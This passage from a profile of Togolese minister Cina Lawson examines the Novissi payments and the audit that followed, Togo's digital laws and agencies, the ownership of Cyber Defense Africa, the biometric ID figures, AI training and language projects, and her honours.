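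For the first phase alone, NK gives a total of 11,314,281,875 CFA francs for 566,567 people. These figures are close to Gay's, and the difference probably comes from counting on different dates. The average is just under 20,000 CFA francs per person (about €30), less than two full monthly payments. The official description, reproduced in Duke Law's *NOVISSI*, had promised monthly aid "throughout the duration of the state of health emergency". The first phase ended after two months, on 9 June 2020.

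Gay at one point gives the early payments as 11.3 million CFA francs, but her own conversion to €17.25 million shows that she means billion. J-PAL labels the rural payments XAF, the code for the Central African franc, but Togo uses the West African franc, XOF. Both currencies have the same fixed rate to the euro, so the value is unaffected.

### The Court of Accounts audit

On 1 February 2023 the Court of Accounts, Togo's supreme audit institution, published an 86-page report on the country's 2020 Covid-19 fund. Some of the 108 billion CFA francs (€165 million) spent in 2020 had gone on things that were not a priority or had no direct link to the pandemic, according to Africanews' *Togo's Covid-19 fund scandal* (2023). The Court found that the commerce ministry had spent €13 million on rice without any trace of an order, and that some cash transfers had gone to people who weren't eligible.

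NK lists the Court's specific objections to Novissi:

- The way money reached the accounts of the two phone companies, Togocom and Moov, did not comply with decree 2020-053/PR.
- The programme did not follow the decree's accounting procedure.
- It paid some expenses without a legal basis.
- It did not apply Article 13 of the decree.

NK adds that the Court wrote to Lawson about the irregularities and that the letters were "sans suite", which could mean that she didn't reply or that nothing came of them. The article attacks the government and calls Novissi an unpunished scandal, so its list is useful but its verdict calls for caution.

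Under the decree, as Gay describes it, Lawson's ministry requested the money, the finance ministry processed the request and the treasury paid the phone companies, which then paid the recipients. The companies had to report to the finance ministry, and Lawson's ministry had to produce statements of expenditure. Lawson was therefore partly responsible for the accounts.

Timing may explain some of the irregularities. NK dates the decree to 2 July 2020, more than three weeks after the first phase ended. The decree that formally created the programme dates from 18 May, about six weeks after payments began. If those dates are right, the government started paying before it had written the rules. That would be understandable in an emergency, but it would also essentially be spending without a legal basis.

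The audit caused an outcry. Opposition MP Gerry Taama called it proof of embezzlement, according to Africanews' *Togo in uproar* (2023). Nathaniel Olympio, another opposition politician, counted irregularities affecting 39 billion of the fund's 183 billion CFA francs, or 21%, in a tweet that appears in Global Voices' *Reports on COVID fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023). Both criticisms concerned the whole fund, of which Novissi was a small part. Togo's rank of 121st out of 180 countries in Transparency International's 2024 corruption index, noted in *Togo. Corruption et fraude documentaire* (2025), helps explain why many people assumed corruption.

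The government replied that the Court "did not establish a report of embezzlement or fraud", and that an ineligible expense in an emergency was not necessarily fictitious or illegal. It seems to be right about the Court's findings, since none of the four objections to Novissi amounts to theft. But poor accounts also make theft harder to detect, so the lack of such a finding does not show that none took place. Novissi should be easier to clear than most programmes, because every payment went to a mobile account and left an electronic record. Matching those records against the treasury's transfers, and publishing the result, would largely settle whether money was stolen.

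Lawson later defended the programme before the National Assembly, but NK claims she convinced hardly anyone. NK also quotes her as calling Novissi a true success story and a break with past methods.

Gay, who otherwise praises Novissi's openness, thought a social affairs ministry would be better placed to run such a programme, because citizens could then see all social spending in one budget. Togo has since moved cash aid away from Lawson's ministry, though not to social affairs. The national identity agency, which comes under the presidency, coordinates the successor programme, ASTRE, and the state's digital agency is one of two partners. The World Bank rated the financial risk as substantial and required a private firm to audit the first two years, because it judged that the Court of Accounts did not yet have the skills. According to allAfrica, ASTRE is due to receive 31.56 billion CFA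 francs in 2027, nearly nine times its 2026 budget. That is almost three times what the first phase of Novissi paid out.

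## Digital administration, AI programmes and international recognition

Novissi relied on the voter roll partly because so few Togolese had an identity card. While the programme was running, the government was also working on laws to make online procedures valid, agencies to run and protect them, and a biometric number for every resident. Parliament had passed the main laws by the end of 2020, but several services took years longer.

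### Four laws and the agencies behind them

The 2017 law on electronic transactions gave legal standing to electronic documents and signatures, so offices can accept online applications in place of signed forms. The 2018 cybersecurity law covers computer crime and the protection of networks. Amnesty International objected that the law also allows up to three years in prison for publishing false information. The 2019 law on personal data lets people find out what data an organisation holds on them, object to it, and have it corrected or erased. The law binds the state as well as companies, according to Data Protection Africa's *Togolese Republic*. A 2020 law provides the basis for biometric identification.

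| Field | Law | Body in charge | In use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online procedures | 2017 | Togo Digital Agency (2021) | Service Public portal, still adding procedures |
| Cybersecurity | 2018 | National Cybersecurity Agency (2019) | National incident response team, since February 2021 |
| Personal data | 2019 | Personal Data Protection Authority (IPDCP) | Authority working since March 2025 |
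| Biometric identity | 2020 | National identity agency | More than 6 million people enrolled, 4.7 million cards handed over |

The Togo Digital Agency, which Lawson launched, runs the Service Public portal. The agency can put a single procedure online quickly. In February 2026 it and the IPDCP began putting surveillance camera registration online, and they opened the service to the public on 27 March (R.E.D, 2026, *Togo adds video surveillance registration to public services platform*). Individuals, businesses and government agencies must all register their cameras there.

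In November 2025 Lawson said Togo aimed to digitise every ministry within eighteen months, or by May 2027. Success is hard to define, because a ministry could call itself digitised whether it posts a form to print out or handles applications entirely online. A better measure would be how many people complete a procedure without visiting an office. In its review of 1 December 2026, her ministry described the digitisation of town halls as unfinished, according to *Le Togo branché à 97 %*, an article on the government news site République Togolaise. The data centre in Lomé, which hosts public and private data, was 45% full.

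### Who controls Cyber Defense Africa

In September 2019, Lawson's ministry chose a joint venture for cybersecurity, more than two years before it did the same for the Equiano cable. The company, Cyber Defense Africa (CDA), belongs to the Togolese state and Asseco Data Systems, part of a large Polish software group. It monitors networks around the clock and runs CERT.tg, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, under authority delegated by the National Cybersecurity Agency.

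The state formally controls Cyber Defense Africa (CDA), with 68% of the shares to Asseco's 32%, according to the company's *Togo and Poland sign an agreement to launch Africa Drone Company* (2026). The state has only a minority stake in CSquared Woezon. CDA's board has five state representatives and two from Asseco, but Asseco has more influence than this suggests, because the managing director, Simon Melchior, previously set up its subsidiary in Nigeria, and Asseco supplied much of what CDA needed to start.

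Asseco probably earned far more as a supplier than it put in as a shareholder. Asseco said the project would cost about €14 million, and the Polish trade publication Altair reported that the contract paid Asseco Data Systems more than €10 million for strategy, equipment and staff training. CDA's share capital is 1.965 billion CFA francs, or about €3 million. If Asseco paid for its 32% in proportion, its stake cost just under €1 million. Togo got a working service from the deal and probably could not have trained the staff alone. But a shareholder that is also the main supplier has less reason to bargain over the price, so the state's five directors needed to do that.

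CDA also has two roles that may conflict. It offers a free public service through CERT.tg and learns which organisations have been attacked, information that local competitors don't have. Its commercial side sells audits, advice and security tests to the same kinds of organisation. The National Cybersecurity Agency would have to make sure that CDA keeps the two roles separate.

The agency counted more than 333,000 incidents from 2021 to 2024, and the annual figure rose from 39,168 to 181,088, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026). Most were minor. Attacks have almost certainly increased, but a team that began work in 2021 would also find more of them each year as it connected more networks, so the count is weak evidence of whether Togo has become safer.

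CDA has since expanded well beyond cybersecurity. In May 2026 Togo and Poland signed an agreement to create Africa Drone Company, which is to build drones in Togo for uses such as border surveillance, farming and mapping. Poland's state development bank is mobilising €24 million for the wider project, which includes an academy for training in AI, cybersecurity and drones. Lawson called CDA "our operational arm", which suggests she sees it as a tool of her ministry rather than an ordinary company.

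### Biometric identity

The e-ID scheme gives each Togolese citizen, and each resident of any nationality, a permanent number tied to personal details and biometric data. The World Bank has provided $72 million for the scheme. The e-ID card is separate from the national identity card, which the government hopes most people will have by 2028, according to République Togolaise's *La DGDN privilégie la mobilité*.

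Official figures for late 2026 don't agree:

- On 29 September, allAfrica reported more than 6 million people enrolled, with only the Kara region left to cover, and said that nearly all of them had their cards.
- On 21 October, allAfrica put the cards produced at about 5.9 million and those handed over at 4.72 million, which left 1.18 million undistributed.
- On 1 December, the ministry's review gave more than 6.3 million enrolled.
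- On 5 December, allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) gave 6.9 million.

All four articles come from the government's news site, which allAfrica republishes. The October article is the most detailed and contradicts the September claim about cards. The two December figures may differ because of timing. Kara has nearly 1 million inhabitants, so the higher figure could include enrolment there that was missing from the ministry's review.

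Population estimates also differ. The ministry describes 6.3 million people as seven in ten Togolese, which implies a population of about 9 million, while the September article uses 8 million. Depending on the estimate, 52% to 59% of the population had a card in hand in October. Even the lower figure is a big change from when enrolment began, when fewer than 15% of Togolese had a national identity card.

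Enrolment is meant to give people access to health care, education, pensions and cash transfers, but the October article still describes this use of the number as something to come. Lawson is not solely responsible for the scheme or its delays. Her ministry lists it among its main projects, but the identity agency that runs it comes under the presidency.

### A data law without an authority

The official gazette published the data protection law on 29 October 2019. The authority meant to enforce it launched on 28 March 2025, according to Togo First. For almost five and a half years, people had legal rights but no specialised body to complain to. During that time, the Novissi researchers handled phone records under their own precautions, which a working authority could have checked independently.

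Togo requires prior authorisation for large-scale collection of biometric data and for transfers of data outside the ECOWAS countries, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026). In October 2026 the IPDCP set out plans to host sensitive government data in Togo or another trusted African country and to train data protection officers over three years. In November it warned people against hunting down internet users for their opinions and publishing their private details, which is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of 20 million CFA francs (about €30,500), as allAfrica reported.

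Refusing the state something will be a harder test for the authority, and it is unclear whether it has ever done so. Its president, Bédiani Béléi, is a lieutenant colonel, and the authority relied on the Togo Digital Agency to build its camera register. The agency handles a great deal of personal data itself, so the authority should be inspecting it as well as working with it.

### Training, languages and connections

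In June 2025 the government and the American start-up Kira Learning launched a free online course in Python programming, the basics of AI, and English for digital jobs. Students from any discipline can enrol. They watch interactive videos, do exercises and get help from an AI tutor, and those who finish receive a joint certificate from Kira and the Togolese universities.

The aim is to train 50,000 students a year. *Togo/ AI, code, English* (2025) puts the first-year pilot at the University of Lomé at 1,500 students, while Togo First's *ISOC-Togo Hosts National Forum on Digital Sovereignty and AI Governance* (2026) gives an initial cohort of 15,000 across the public universities. One figure may have an extra or missing zero, or the two may describe different stages. Either way, these are targets, and the number of students who complete the course would be more useful, since most students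 in free online courses usually don't finish.

Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo") is more original. Most AI systems handle French and English far better than Togo's languages, so a farmer who speaks only Moba gains little from a chatbot or an online form. The project is supposed to fix this in stages:

1. Volunteers go online to read, translate and check sentences in their own language, and linguists supervise the results.
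2. After a one-month pilot in Ewe, Kabiye and Moba, the project extends to the other 47 national languages. The whole first phase lasts seven months.
3. Zindi, an African platform for data science contests, runs four competitions with $40,000 in prizes. Entrants use the data to build open-source models that recognise speech, produce it and translate.
4. The government puts the models into public services.

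The Togo AI Lab runs the project, which began on 2 October 2026 and should last three years, according to allAfrica's sponsored article *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026). allAfrica reported in July that the target for each language is at least 50 hours of validated speech and 6,000 pairs of translated sentences. Across 50 languages, that is 2,500 hours and 300,000 pairs. To reach that total within the first phase, volunteers would have to produce nearly 400 validated hours a month after the pilot.

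That looks very optimistic for the smaller languages. Their speakers are probably the least likely to be online, and some of these languages have no alphabet, so nobody can read sentences aloud in them until linguists agree on a way to write them. Ewe and Kabiye have a much better chance. Fifty hours can be enough to adapt an existing speech model to a narrow task, such as asking which document someone needs. The sponsored article also suggests that patients could describe symptoms to a carer who doesn't speak their language. That would need much more testing, because a mistranslated symptom can do real harm.

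The largest sum is for internet connections. On 18 December 2024 the World Bank (2024) approved $100 million for a digital acceleration project that should link about 8,000 public institutions to broadband and give more than a million people new or better internet access. The planned sites include 6,849 schools, 804 health facilities and 136 town halls, according to ConstructAfrica. Togo is borrowing the money as a $28 million credit and a $72 million loan with a shorter maturity, according to Early Warning System's *Togo Digital Acceleration Project*, and the project runs until January 2030. Reports from October 2026 still describe the school and clinic connections as planned.

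These projects are supposed to form part of a national AI strategy. The government mentions the strategy in its announcements but gives no overall budget or targets, so the individual projects are easier to judge. Lawson came closest to outlining the strategy in Cotonou, Benin, in November 2025, when she named education, shared computing and common rules on data as priorities. Her plans included an AI agent for Togo's schools, meaning a program that carries out tasks with some independence.

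### What Lawson has said about AI

Lawson mostly presents AI as a way to improve public services and help young people find work. In July 2026 she described language models as "essential public infrastructure" and said the Togolese tools would be sovereign, safe and inclusive. On 21 October she spoke at the World Bank's summit in Seoul, in a session on AI's potential in developing economies. She presented four projects: Novissi, the training course, Voix du Togo and the digital acceleration project. Most Novissi recipients joined in the first phase, which used no machine learning, so it is a weaker example of AI than it sounds.

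The risks Lawson talks about are mainly that Togo could be left out or become dependent on others. In Cotonou, she said that "no country will fund an AI data center alone" and called for West African countries to build a shared one (Dossavi, 2025, *Togo Outlines AI Strategy Centered on Education and Regional Data Governance*). In November 2026, she told a cybersecurity conference in Lomé that digital services only work if people trust them, and urged administrations to build in data protection at every stage (Akpa, 2026, *Togo Cyber Arena*). That speech was about security in general. She has said much less about the use of AI for surveillance or about errors in AI systems, such as those of the Novissi model.

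Lawson's talk of sovereignty is also in some tension with Togo's reliance on foreign companies. She called the training course "a strategic investment in Togo's technological sovereignty", but an American company provides it. A Polish company co-owns CDA, and in October 2026 Faure Gnassingbé signed a wider cooperation agreement with China's Huawei. Togo is too small to build everything itself, and using several foreign partners at least keeps it from relying on one. How much independence it gains will depend on what it can run without them.

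### International roles

According to ITU's *H.E. Cina Lawson*, Lawson sits on the commission of AI for Good, the ITU's programme on using AI for development. It also lists her as co-chair of the World Economic Forum's council on GovTech (technology for government) and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as identity and payments). She also sits on the World Bank Group's advisory council on gender and development and the board of Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), which tests anti-poverty programmes. In November 2022 she joined the external advisory board of the Center for Effective Global Action (CEGA), a development research centre at Berkeley, for a renewable two-year term.

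Dean Karlan, who founded IPA, and Joshua Blumenstock, a co-director of CEGA, helped write the main study of Novissi, so Lawson's seats on the two organisations' boards are not independent endorsements of the programme. Researchers often invite officials they have worked with onto such boards, and there is nothing improper about it. The study also reported the model's errors openly.

### Honours

| Year | Giver | Honour | Stated reason |
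|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | World Economic Forum | Young Global Leader | Programme for leaders under 40 |
| 2012 | Forbes | 20 Youngest Power Women in Africa | Youth and influence |
| 2019 | Harvard Kennedy School | Alumni Public Service Award | Her work on Togo's digital sector |
| 2021 | Fisher Center for Business Analytics, Berkeley | Woman of the Year | Novissi's use of unconventional data to target and pay aid |
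| 2022 | Rest of World, a technology magazine | List of 100 global tech changemakers | Her contributions to Togo's digital sector |
| 2025 | Togolese state | Commander of the Order of Mono | None in her ITU biography |

She also won an innovation prize in January 2019 from Les Napoléons, a French professional network.

It is uncertain whether Lawson was the first African woman to win the Harvard award. Koba calls her the first African female politician to win it since it began in 1997, and the ITU calls her the first African woman public servant to do so. Harvard Kennedy School's own profile of her doesn't include the claim. The World Economic Forum's biography does, but it shares so many figures and phrases with the ITU's that both probably come from the same text, perhaps one her ministry supplied. The claim may well be true, but a list of past winners would be better evidence than another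 biography.

The ITU biography also calls the Order of Mono Togo's highest civilian honour. That description applies to the order as a whole, and Lawson's grade, commander, is the third of five. The award came from the state she serves as a minister, so it is better evidence of her standing with the government than of her results.

The Fisher Center is at the same university as Blumenstock and Emily Aiken, the main study's first author, but in a different school. It is unclear whether either of them had any part in choosing Lawson. The award's timing matters more, because the jury could reward a new idea and a fast launch but couldn't yet know how much difference the money had made. The centre honoured Lawson in October 2021, before the main study came out in a journal and more than three years before the trial of the rural payments did.

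Harvard's award came before Novissi, so Harvard can't have given it for that programme. In its profile of Lawson, the school cites the rise of mobile internet in Togo from 3% in 2012 to 49% in 2018. The 49% may be inflated in the same way as the later 74%. The award is good evidence that Harvard admired her work, but it doesn't show how much of the growth was due to her.
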